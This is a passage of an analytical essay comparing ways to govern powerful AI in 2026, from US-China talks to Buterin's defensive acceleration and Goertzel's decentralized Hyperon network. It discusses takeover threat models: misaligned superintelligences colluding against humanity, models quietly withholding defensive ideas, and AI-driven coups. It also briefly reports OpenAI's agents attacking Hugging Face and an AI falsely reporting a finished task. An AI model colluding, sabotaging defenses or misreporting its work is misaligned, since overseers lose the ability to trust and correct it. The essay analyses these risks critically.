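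But five years is a long time in an intelligence explosion, and by then the members might be far too powerful for anyone to make them renegotiate. Forethought wants to fix each country's share of the votes so that none can gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens, but admits that the frozen shares could eventually become very unrepresentative. It rejects giving each country one vote because people in about a hundred small countries would then each have at least a hundred times as much voting power as an American.

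The author tentatively prefers an international project to the other feasible options, but lists concentration of power among the main reasons for hesitating. The author's doubts have since grown. In Forethought's newsletter version, the author thinks it more likely than before that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Either possibility would weaken the case for giving anyone a monopoly.

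### Talks between the United States and China

The closest thing to international steering in late 2026 is talks between Washington and Beijing. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they still agreed on an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November.

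On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and afterward Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". This was a real change from September, but KJZZ notes that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

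Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". He also said that American labs had to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would be difficult to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a person or software approved a strike.

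Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state-media account, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

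The two governments have not yet announced any limit on training or any right to inspect each other's labs, so the talks are weak evidence that China would accept an American-led monopoly. They are better evidence for more modest cooperation, such as a working incident channel, which could let one government ask about an alarming event before deciding to attack, and shared testing methods, which might eventually help inspectors judge whether a country was in good standing. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

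## The case for many competing developers and wide access

A coalition of democracies would still put the most powerful AI under one board, and people who favor many competing developers doubt that anyone could stop that board from abusing its power. They want several independent organizations to have powerful AI, and the public to have something nearly as good, so that others can resist anyone who abuses it. The developers don't need to share a network or an owner, but the arrangement works only while none of them gets far ahead.

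### Naam's plural AI

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer who worked at Microsoft for thirteen years, calls this "plural AI". In *Two AI futures to choose from*, he compares it with a world that relies on one superintelligent system, which is safe only if the first people to build such a system also built it well. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world. He accepts them because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the past century, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who would concentrate it again. He argues that the fear of tyranny is based on history, while the fear of runaway AI is based largely on thought experiments. That's true, but there could hardly be historical examples of runaway AI when nobody has yet built the kind of system the thought experiments describe.

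Naam gave more detail in *Plural AI* (2026), an interview dated 2 November. He considers several competing companies with closed weights much less risky than a single laboratory, and thinks open weights reduce the danger of monopoly further. A reader can therefore accept his argument for competition and still object to publishing weights.

He sees no natural monopoly in language models, because customers can switch between them with almost no difficulty. Operating systems were different, since programs written for Windows kept people on Windows. Switching models could get harder once a model holds years of a company's records and runs its daily work. Easy switching also mainly limits what a developer can charge, and doesn't stop the developer from keeping its best model for itself.

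Naam would also like developers to use their AI systems to check one another's. This might expose a secret loyalty, since a plotter who had corrupted one company's auditing tools wouldn't control its rivals' tools. But the auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the rivals would need access to each other's model internals and training data, which companies are especially reluctant to show competitors.

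One of Naam's readers objected that diversity isn't automatically good, giving a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a counterexample. Naam rejects the comparison and groups AI with information technologies such as the printing press. He quotes Pope Alexander VI, who warned in 1501 that presses could spread serious evils and that the Church had to keep full control of them. Presses did threaten the Church's power, as Martin Luther's challenge to it showed sixteen years later.

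Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself "could pose a material extinction risk". That condition is demanding, since it doesn't cover a person who uses a model to make a weapon, and by the time anyone had conclusive evidence of the danger, it might be too late to reverse wide access. Naam still held his view in the interview, less than four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

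### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, reaches a similar position from a gloomier view of AI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that AI differs from technologies like the printing press because it is a new type of mind that might overtake our own. He takes the risk of extinction seriously, but he also distrusts plans to prevent it by giving a few people extreme and secretive power.

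Buterin's reason is that AI could remove an old limit on tyranny. Emperors couldn't watch everyone in a large empire, so opponents could usually regroup somewhere distant. OpenAI was then serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar tools would let even a five-person board control a whole country. He also ran polls on three platforms, asking what to do with a technology too dangerous for general use. Large majorities preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, no matter who held it, though the respondents were not a random sample.

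He proposes defensive acceleration, or "d/acc": speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority. His model is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so helped it survive with much of its power in the hands of its cantons. He would speed up four kinds of defense:

- Physical defense includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, such as the satellite internet that Ukraine has used during the war.
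- Biological defense includes air filters, ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, early detection of epidemics, and vaccines that people can make locally.
- Cyber defense includes secure chips and operating systems, and cryptography that lets people prove one fact about themselves without revealing anything else.
- Information defense includes prediction markets and Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

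Buterin's update, *d/acc* (2025), explains why he wants defense, decentralization and acceleration together. If people spread power without improving defense, attacking stays easy, and the result is either a catastrophe or a ruler who takes over as everyone's protector. He thinks many enthusiasts for decentralized AI overlook this. Defense under central control fails when the central authority is the danger. Trying to slow down all technology gives up large benefits and gives an advantage to whoever cheats.

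In the update, Buterin also answers critics who say superintelligence may arrive long before these defenses do. He would start with legal liability for the harm AI causes, perhaps extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks so that they have a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He calls both measures stopgaps, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He also admits that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models, so much of this defensive work would need public or charitable funding.

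### His reply to *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI takes control of the world and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

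He illustrates this with rough numbers for airborne disease. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together that is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to between 0.67 and 1, so outbreaks would generally die out. The calculation assumes that nearly everyone has these protections and that they don't overlap, and a designed germ could be worse than measles. But Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defense, because he thinks a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail might deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose.

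Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers with excellent AI for finding bugs can fix them before release. Someone facing a superhuman persuader could have a slightly weaker AI on their own computer, loyal to them, to point out the tricks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. It's a good question, because Buterin's argument depends on people deploying defenses promptly as well as inventing them.

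All of these defenses fail if one developer gets far enough ahead. Buterin therefore fears the plan to build one aligned AI and help it win, since nobody would have any countermeasures left if it turned out misaligned. He wants technology to spread enough to maintain a balance of power. He still favors slowing superintelligence down, and he doesn't think speeding up frontier AI is good just because the work is open source.

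### Weyl's existing superintelligence

Naam and Buterin argue about how many people should control powerful machines, while Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, questions the idea of a machine separate from people. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk in which he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. His examples are corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can do things that no individual can. He would treat AI as another way of extending human relationships.

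Weyl thinks this changes what engineers should build. In his view, a system cut off from people lacks the feedback that would keep it stable, and it's less useful because it isn't part of how people work. His example is kaizen, the Japanese approach to manufacturing in which workers learned enough about the whole production process to improve their own part of it. On this view, if an AI replaced the workers, the factory would lose the knowledge that made it improve.

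Calling a corporation superintelligent, though, overlooks the fact that its people can refuse orders, which matters for coups. Weyl's argument works better as advice on how to design AI than as a prediction that it will stay dependent on people.

Economics gives some reason to expect AI to arrive as a group of systems. Jang's *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* summarizes a paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who note that frontier models are expensive and more powerful than most tasks require. Companies therefore have an incentive to combine many cheaper, specialized agents, which might together amount to AGI. But many agents can still have one owner, as OpenAI's swarm did.

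### Publishing weights and selling access

Naam's "broad access" could mean that developers let everyone pay to use their models, or that they publish the weights. Both would let hospitals and software companies defend themselves with powerful AI, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Selling access to everyone | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model? | Anyone who can pay, while the developer allows it | Anyone with suitable hardware |
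| Can the developer cut people off? | Yes | No |
| Can users alter the model? | Only as far as the developer permits | Yes, including its safeguards |
| Can the developer withdraw a dangerous model? | Yes | No, because copies remain |
| Do users have a say in the next model? | No | No |

Paid access to a model is enough for a software company that wants to find its own bugs, but not for Buterin's loyal personal AI, because a company that hosts the model can change whose interests the model serves. Access can also end suddenly, as it did for foreign users of Anthropic's newest models after the Commerce Department's order in June. That order would have had little effect if the weights had already been public.

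Publishing a model's weights also creates risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, warns that current rules aren't equipped to deal with models that nobody can withdraw after release. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that open models would probably undermine most of the defenses Amodei has proposed. The benefits are also smaller than the word "open" suggests. Scott (2026) notes that the training data and much of the development process often remain secret, and that the public gets a corporate product without owning it or having a say in how it is made. Open models also tend to trail the best closed ones, so they may not give the public anything equal to what the leading companies keep for themselves.

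Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI is dangerous but objects to a handful of private companies gaining the power to decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete, though he doesn't want openness at all costs. The commons would let outsiders build models as well as use them. A subscription or a downloaded model doesn't give that ability to people who can't afford to train their own.

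### Do many developers mean dispersed power?

Having many developers spreads power only if they stay independent and roughly equal. Buterin himself explained on 80,000 Hours' podcast how equality could break down. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays the same. If the growth rate rises as AI improves, the ratio grows. Suppose one developer's AI scores 2 on some scale, a rival's scores 1.6, and each score is squared every year. After three years the scores are 256 and about 43, so the leader's score has gone from 25% higher than the rival's to nearly six times as high.

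In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees with Buterin that a single hegemon is dangerous but doubts that Buterin's defenses would hold. He fears that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during an intelligence explosion. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects aligning it to set a company back by more than three months.

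Tom Davidson answered that six months seems acceptable, because even a superintelligence would need years to build the factories and robots for a takeover. That delay wouldn't apply if an AI could take over through hacking and persuasion alone. Davidson saw Buterin's argument as another reason to oppose a single AGI project.

Competitors could also merge. The American companies do so in one ending of *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo suggests that a misaligned AI might arrange a merger itself, or drive its developer's rivals out of business with better products. Naam answers that customers can easily leave, but this won't help if the leader's product is much better. The government could use competition law to block a merger, if it wanted to. Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, summarizes an argument by Alex Chalmers that decentralization works only within a framework that sets limits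 and allows intervention when something goes wrong. So even a world of many developers needs a capable government, and the leading American developers are all subject to the same one.

#### Collusion between AI systems

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup report, thinks that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. One commenter replied that if there were three, one might do better by helping humanity defeat the other two. In return it might get, say, 80% of all future resources, instead of the third it would get from an equal split. Another commenter answered that people couldn't verify or enforce such a deal, and that the AI would break it once it no longer needed them. Finnveden agreed that collusion wasn't certain, but doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much.

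Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argued that even hundreds of top companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data, so the models might share the same faults. They might also quietly fail to produce the defenses that could stop an AI takeover. Davidson suggested that a company could test for this by separately asking its AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects, then treating a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what a missing idea proved. If he's right, Naam's mutual checks would need AI systems trained in different ways, not just by different companies.

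#### Common suppliers

*All Watched Over* (2026) notes that AI has been getting bigger and moving into larger data centers, and warns that the few organizations able to pay for them could capture the economic value. Those few also depend on one another and on the same suppliers, notably Taiwan's chip factories. For example, Anthropic has trained models on chips from Google, which has both invested in Anthropic and competed with it. A supplier, or a government with power over one, could weaken several developers at once.

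Buterin supports public AI projects that would spread the technology more widely, but these would have to buy chips too. His proposed emergency pause also depends on the concentrated supply chain. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one without military ties, all signed a permit each week. Each permit would cover every chip in the world, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favored army or company. But any one body could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and the scheme would fail if many independent factories could make chips that worked without a permit.

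## The case for a decentralized network

Competing developers share a weak point if they all buy chips from the same few suppliers. That dependence would matter much less if powerful AI could run on ordinary computers around the world, with no company or government in charge. Ben Goertzel thinks this is possible and is the safest route to superintelligence. He makes the fullest case for it in two essays from June 2026, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* and *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*. The first is a response to the paper Anthropic published on 4 June.

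Goertzel has a stake in the answer. He runs SingularityNET, which he founded in 2017 and which is building the kind of network he recommends. Miller (2026), in *Ben Goertzel Critiques Government Control of AI Companies*, describes it as a decentralized marketplace for AI services. In 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with partners including Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. People use the alliance's digital token, FET, to pay for AI services and take part in governance, so the token could become very valuable if the network succeeds. Goertzel acknowledges that the main creators will have "a privileged position for a while" and will be able to profit from it.

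### Why he rejects both a pause and a race

Goertzel objects that the verifiable pause Anthropic proposes works only if AGI needs enormous data centers, which inspectors can find and watch. If AGI can run on scattered, ordinary machines, inspectors have nothing obvious to look for. He also notes Anthropic's concession that arms-control agreements took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". And unlike missiles, AI makes a country richer, so a rich military power would be asking poorer countries to give up economic growth.

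Anthropic recently delayed training, although colleagues of Goertzel had doubted it would ever slow down. Goertzel's main objection remains, because the delay doesn't bind other developers.

OpenAI's plan, as Goertzel describes it, is for the United States to stay ahead while making sure that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Under the plan, government evaluators would test frontier models but couldn't block their release. Goertzel gives three reasons to doubt that a developer can keep its AI defensive. Anyone with a model's weights can train the defensive behavior out of it. The people who deploy the model decide how to use it. And those people may work for the US military, whose secretary has promised to "go on offense, not just on defense". Goertzel also expects the technology to reach everyone else within months, whoever leads.

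### Why he distrusts companies and governments

Goertzel argues that companies ultimately aim to make money for shareholders and states aim for their own dominance. Both may want safe AI, but they treat safety as a limit on how they pursue those goals. An AI that faithfully serves a company or a country could therefore harm everyone else.

His account is too simple, because Anthropic's directors can legally weigh a public purpose against profit, and voters can remove a government that neglects their welfare. But competition and rivalry push companies and states in the direction he describes, and a leader with enough obedient AI might no longer have to worry about voters.

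Goertzel gives another reason in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), his reply to Amodei's September essay. He treats evil as something that happens to people, companies and countries when self-protection or grandiosity gets out of control, and he says it has happened to him more than once. On this view, it is a mistake to look for someone who can be trusted with AGI, because anyone can become untrustworthy. But this must also be true of the people who run a network. The argument favors whatever arrangement is best at correcting its leaders, which could be a network or a well-designed democracy.

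Goertzel made a similar argument in his reply to Bernie Sanders. According to Miller, he objected that giving one company or government control of AI would concentrate power dangerously and hold back useful applications. Sanders's plan doesn't go that far, since it would keep the companies separate, but the objection has some force because one shareholder would sit on every board. The two men start from a similar idea, that AI should belong to everyone. Goertzel wants "everyone's thing to be more powerful than anyone's thing". They disagree about whether the US government can represent everyone.

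Sanders now wants to ban superintelligence outright. A ban would be much harder to enforce against a network with no owner than against a handful of companies.

### What counts as success

Goertzel sets a lower bar than most alignment researchers. He thinks people use "alignment" to mean both that an AI shares human goals and that it never does anything terrible to humans. He considers only the second essential and calls it "acatastrophe". An AI that meets this standard may have strange aims of its own, but it doesn't kill, enslave or torment people or ruin their lives. Goertzel criticizes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for proposing to give AI "maternal instincts". He considers this the hardest version of the problem and would rather rely on an architecture that people can inspect and correct.

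A world could escape catastrophe as Goertzel defines it and still be one that many people in this debate want to avoid. The prosperous oligarchy that 80,000 Hours describes would not count as a catastrophe, since nobody there has to be killed or enslaved. Goertzel's case against such a world therefore has to draw on his objections to concentrated power.

### Hyperon and ASI:Chain

Goertzel's AI system is called Hyperon. It combines neural networks with several older approaches to AI:

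- AtomSpace is a store of knowledge in the form of a graph, with facts and concepts linked to one another. Many machines can each hold part of it.
- Probabilistic Logic Networks, or PLN, draw conclusions from uncertain information.
- MOSES improves small programs by generating variants and testing them, somewhat like natural selection.
- ECAN decides which parts of the system's knowledge deserve attention.

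ASI:Chain is a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together so that none can secretly change it. Its computers can also run programs jointly and check one another's results. Hyperon and ASI:Chain use the same programming language, MeTTa, which should make it easier to move selected parts of Hyperon's reasoning onto the blockchain. In June, SingularityNET was still rolling out ASI:Chain and debugging much of the related software.

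### The seven conditions

Goertzel thinks that the safety of decentralization depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges, and that Hyperon running on ASI:Chain does well on all of them.

#### Chokepoint

The first AGI might need a giant supercomputer, which governments could find and limit, or it might run on everyday hardware. Goertzel expects Hyperon to manage without giant data centers. Large language models learn by backpropagation, which sends corrections back through the entire neural network. Hyperon can use methods such as predictive coding, in which each part learns more from its immediate surroundings, so the machines shouldn't need such fast connections. (Spreading the training of ordinary language models over many sites is a separate problem.)

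Goertzel concludes that a pause is unenforceable and that the only choice left is between kinds of decentralized AI. But a few chip factories and data centers remain a chokepoint unless someone builds an AGI that doesn't need them, which Goertzel is trying to do. If he succeeds, Buterin's proposed emergency measure of cutting the world's computing power by limiting those facilities would no longer work. Goertzel could reply that someone else would have found an efficient method anyway. That may be right, but a delay of even ten years could make a large difference to safety.

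#### Observability

People can't control an AI well if they can't tell what it's doing, whether it has rewritten its own code or whether someone has copied it. A language model's reasoning is largely hidden in billions of numbers. Goertzel says people can read Hyperon's chains of logic, search its knowledge and examine the programs it evolves. He says putting these on a public blockchain would make them more visible than anything in a company's laboratory.

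If this works, it is a real advantage over a black box. But Hyperon also contains neural networks, which would be no easier to read than anyone else's, and nobody could follow the millions of steps a global network might take every second. Making code public also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL, open-source software that protected much of the internet, for about two years before anyone reported it.

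A commenter on the essay described another approach, in which a separate system checks what happened instead of reading an AI's explanation. In his own setup, this caught an AI that had reported finishing a task it never performed. Such a check is useful, but it would also work on a company's black-box models.

#### Takeoff

Goertzel says nobody knows whether AI will improve itself gradually or suddenly. He thinks Hyperon would be safer either way because it improves through small steps that people can follow, such as a revised belief or a newly tested program.

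Speed still matters, because people need time to understand those steps and act on them. The outline of Shapira's 2026 debate with Goertzel gives 2029 as Goertzel's date for AGI and has a chapter on going from AGI to superintelligence "in a Matter of Months". A worldwide group of volunteers and companies would struggle to review a change that fast, even if each step were readable.

#### Forkability

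The crux, according to Goertzel, is forkability, which is how easily someone can copy all or part of an AI system and run it for their own ends. He accepts that open weights are easy to misuse, but argues that a network is different because much of its value comes from being connected. Someone might copy Hyperon's code, but they would not get the constantly updated knowledge, the other AI agents, or the participants' identities and reputations.

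He calls this a "soft moat". It makes a copy less useful without making copying impossible. In his second essay, he tries to strengthen it with cryptography.

#### Lead-scaling

Lead-scaling is the question of whether a large network keeps pulling ahead of a small breakaway group. Companies protect their leads with secrecy, which spies can defeat. Goertzel expects his network to stay ahead by attracting participants, since each one adds knowledge and helps it improve faster than any copy could.

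Suppose the network's capability grows by 10% a month and a stolen copy's by 5%. A year after the theft, the network is about 3.1 times as capable as the system that was stolen, and the copy is about 1.8 times as capable. If a fixed level of capability is enough to design a terrible weapon, the copy becomes more dangerous even as it falls further behind the network.

#### Offense and defense

Goertzel thinks a decentralized network would protect against attacks better than one company's safety team. He compares his network to an immune system because thousands of independent participants would look for threats, trace their sources and quickly share fixes. He concedes that the network couldn't recall a virus once someone had released it.

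Craig Kaplan, the owner of superintelligence.com, has a similar idea. In Shapira's *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, a debate from November 2026, he puts the risk of AI causing human extinction at 10%. He thinks that giving millions of people a personal superintelligence could reduce it below 1%, and that networks of AI systems checking one another's work faster than humans can think could reduce it below 0.01%. That thousandfold reduction depends on a kind of network that nobody has tested at that level, so the figure deserves little weight. He and Shapira also disagreed about whether peaceful AI systems could survive next to one trying to conquer everything. Goertzel's immune system faces the same difficulty if the attacker is as capable as the defenders.

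#### Stewardship

The last condition is that whoever is in charge wants what is good for people and is competent enough to achieve it. Goertzel says a network's goals would be "some blend of its participants", which he considers closer to general welfare than profit or national power. He admits that rich participants can distort an open network and that "whales", who hold large numbers of tokens, can take over its votes. He proposes giving more weight to participants with good reputations and setting constitutional limits on what the majority can do.

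A network's participants don't represent all of humanity, though. Many would join to earn money, so their combined goals might look a lot like a profit motive. Goertzel worries elsewhere in the essay about who would provide a basic income in the Central African Republic once AI takes over much of the world's work. Few people there own the kind of computer they would need to take part in his network, so they could easily have less influence over it than Americans do.

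### Making the network hard to copy

Goertzel's second essay describes "cryptographic laterality", which is meant to protect the part of Hyperon that chooses its next reasoning step. A logic engine usually has a vast number of possible steps, most of which don't help solve the problem. Hyperon would start by reasoning slowly and badly, record what worked, and use those patterns to choose better next time. It would also combine patterns from different fields, such as biology and finance, into a general control policy that Goertzel expects to be much better than anything learned in one field.

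To prevent a thief from copying that policy, Goertzel proposes never storing it in one place. The network splits it into pieces by secret sharing, as a coalition of states might split the key to its model weights. The machines that hold the pieces then work out each decision together without reassembling the policy. He writes that the intelligence becomes an event that the network performs, so there is no file to steal.

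#### A 3-of-5 example

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and the network wants any three of five machines to be able to recover it. It picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and uses them to make a curve:

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² (mod 11)

"Mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Setting x to 0 gives the secret, so no machine gets that value. Each machine gets the value for its own number instead:

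| Machine | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 + 2 = 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 + 8 = 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 + 18 = 34 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 + 12 + 32 = 51 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 + 15 + 50 = 72 | 6 |

Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any three machines can work backward to its value at 0. Machines 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 × 1 = −26, and −26 + 33 = 7.

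(Adding a multiple of 11 doesn't change the remainder.) Machines 3, 4 and 5 use different multipliers and get the same answer:

10 × 1 − 15 × 7 + 6 × 6 = −59, and −59 + 66 = 7.

The shares held by two machines reveal nothing about the secret, because for each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one curve fits both shares. A real system would use a far larger number than 11, so that guessing the secret would be practically impossible.

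#### Using the secret without revealing it

Secure multiparty computation lets machines calculate directly with their shares of the control policy, without reassembling it. If three machines reassembled the policy whenever they needed it, a thief could steal it by watching only one of them.

Addition is the simplest case. Suppose the network has a second secret, 2, and uses the curve 2 + x + x² (mod 11) to split it into the shares 4, 8, 3, 0 and 10. Each machine adds its two shares together, which gives 5, 7, 4, 7 and 5. Machines 1, 2 and 3 then combine their totals as before:

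3 × 5 − 3 × 7 + 1 × 4 = −2, and −2 + 11 = 9.

The machines have computed the sum of the two secrets, 9, but they can't work out either secret from the sum alone. In Goertzel's scheme, the result would be a narrow instruction to the AI, such as to follow a particular rule, ask another machine for information or refuse the task.

Multiplying or comparing secret numbers takes more messages between the machines, so running an entire AI on secret numbers would be very slow. Goertzel would let most of the reasoning run normally and protect only the small part that makes the most valuable choices. Low-risk tasks could run on one machine, while a task that could contribute to a catastrophe would need many machines and human review. If such a task involved biology, chemistry and security, he would require trusted participants from each field and independent checkers.

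The number of machines needed to use the secret also determines how many can block a decision. In the 3-of-5 example, three machines can leak the secret, but three can also block its use by not taking part. If the network required all five, stealing the secret would be harder, but any one machine could stop the process if its owner objected or its power failed. This gives participants some ability to stop the network's most dangerous work, but not the ordinary reasoning that runs outside the protected layer.

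#### The danger threshold

Goertzel doesn't expect to make theft impossible. He wants whatever a thief can extract or rebuild to stay below the level at which it could help cause a catastrophe. The condition is

Fork < θ < Cap

Here Cap is the whole network's capability at dangerous tasks, Fork is the most capability an adversary with a given budget and amount of time could get from the network, and θ (theta) is the danger threshold.

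Suppose the network scores 100 on some scale, a thief can build a copy that scores 20, and a system becomes dangerous at 30. The scheme works in this case because the copy is too weak to be dangerous. But in one of Goertzel's own scenarios, terrorists need an AI only a tenth as intelligent as the global network to make a devastating bioweapon. That lowers the threshold to 10, half the copy's score. Nobody can reliably measure the threshold for biological weapons, so it would be hard to know whether a stolen copy would fall below it. The same budget also buys a thief more computing power every year as computing gets cheaper.

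The scheme is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's emphasis on observability. In his first essay he praises reasoning that everyone can inspect, but in the second he proposes hiding the most powerful part of the system from everyone, including its owners. He also proposes cryptographic proofs that would reveal selected facts about the policy, and records of which machines approved each use. These might show that the machines followed the rules, but it would be much harder to discover that the policy had acquired a bad aim nobody thought to test for.

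### The limits he concedes

Goertzel acknowledges that a decentralized network could go wrong, and that the worst case is a biological attack. An attacker might need an advantage in only one field for a short time, while defenders have to be ready for everything. He replies that secrecy at a large company wouldn't reliably protect people either, because spies and reverse engineering would eventually spread the technology. But even a few years' delay could help if people used the time to install the air filters and develop the vaccines that Buterin recommends.

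Goertzel calls imitation the main remaining attack. Someone could ask the network many questions and train another AI to give the same answers, which is known as distillation. He would try to detect suspicious questions, limit how many questions each user can ask, and keep changing the control policy so that imitations quickly become outdated. The limits would make the network less open, and someone would have to decide whom they applied to.

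The network would also be unprotected early on, because the moat depends on reputations and a large private record of past reasoning, which a new network doesn't have. A thief who copied Hyperon at that stage could start building a record almost as early as the network did. The protection would therefore be weakest if Hyperon became highly capable soon after launch, as Goertzel hopes.

Even strong cryptography wouldn't stop authorized participants from agreeing to do something terrible. One person might also pose as thousands of participants and outvote the real ones, and a single carelessly saved log could expose the policy. A reader of the essay worried that the network would be vulnerable because it still acts as a single system, and suggested giving each person an AI that defends their own data. That would remove the central target, but it would also give up the collective advantage Goertzel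 is counting on.

Governance is the largest gap in the argument for a decentralized network. Goertzel says that preventing the capture of ASI:Chain is an unsolved engineering problem, and that "we still need" decentralized governance that works during the approach to superintelligence. His case against companies and states compares their actual faults with a network government that doesn't exist yet.

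### Could a rich state rebuild the network?

Goertzel's first condition makes one of his others harder to meet. He argues that governments can't contain AGI because it will run on ordinary hardware. If it does, a rich state needs nothing scarce to build its own. It can run Hyperon's open-source code in data centers it already has, where the machines are far better connected than they would be over home internet.

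Even if a modest amount of computing power were enough for AGI, more would still be useful. In Epoch AI's projection, one company has the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips in 2030. If an ordinary computer has a twentieth of an H100's power, a network would need two billion ordinary computers to match that company.

Goertzel's best answer is that the network's advantage would come from people in many countries and professions, not from hardware. They would contribute knowledge that a state can't simply buy. A hospital in Brazil or a laboratory in Japan might share data with an open network but refuse it to a foreign army. In July, Goertzel told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that the breakthrough would come from bringing together specialists and servers around the world. If capability depends mostly on this kind of cooperation, AGI could run on ordinary machines and still be difficult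 for a state to reproduce.

But a large state has hospitals, universities and companies too, and could pay or order them to join. It could also take part in the open network under other names and keep its own improvements secret, which would give it the network's public knowledge plus its own. Goertzel could make this less attractive by protecting more of the network, but that would make it less open.

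Goertzel's argument is therefore much stronger against a small group of thieves than against a state or a giant company. He concedes that a determined state can sometimes rebuild enough of the network's advantage elsewhere. That is a serious concession, because heads of government and the leaders of AI projects are among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. The network might still help their opponents by giving them a capable AI that the plotters didn't control, but that AI would have to be nearly as good as the plotters' own.

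SingularityNET's own plans also suggest that concentrated hardware is useful. Mugglehead's *SingularityNET constructs global supercomputer network for AGI development* reports that the organization was building a network of supercomputers for Hyperon, with tokens controlling access. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI* includes "community-owned GPU clouds" in its summary of a talk by Goertzel. Hyperon may still manage without the very largest data centers, as Goertzel claims, but somebody has to pay for the machines, and their owners could gain influence over the network.

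### What Hyperon has shown so far

Goertzel said in June that he was increasingly optimistic that his team would soon outperform the big companies' language models in important practical ways. The evidence so far is thin. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls a system named OmegaClaw the first thing to come out of the Hyperon work. He describes an OmegaClaw agent, Max, that read a mathematical paper on honesty, related it to its own past behavior and modified itself. This is the developer's account of one agent, and it doesn't show how Max would compare with another system on the same tasks. Language models can also produce convincing discussions of their own conduct.

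After a conference in July, the team discussed how to measure such agents more systematically. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel proposes a range of tests instead of a single score, covering learning, cost, how well agents work together and how easily people can govern them. The team would establish a baseline, then add new components to see which ones helped. This plan is sensible and would provide much better evidence than one agent's story.

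In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which Goertzel also leads, examines OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra using results from ARC Prize. ARC Prize is an independent organization that tests AI on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% on its standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Goertzel's two essays cite no independent test of Hyperon, and there don't appear to be any public results comparable to Astra's.

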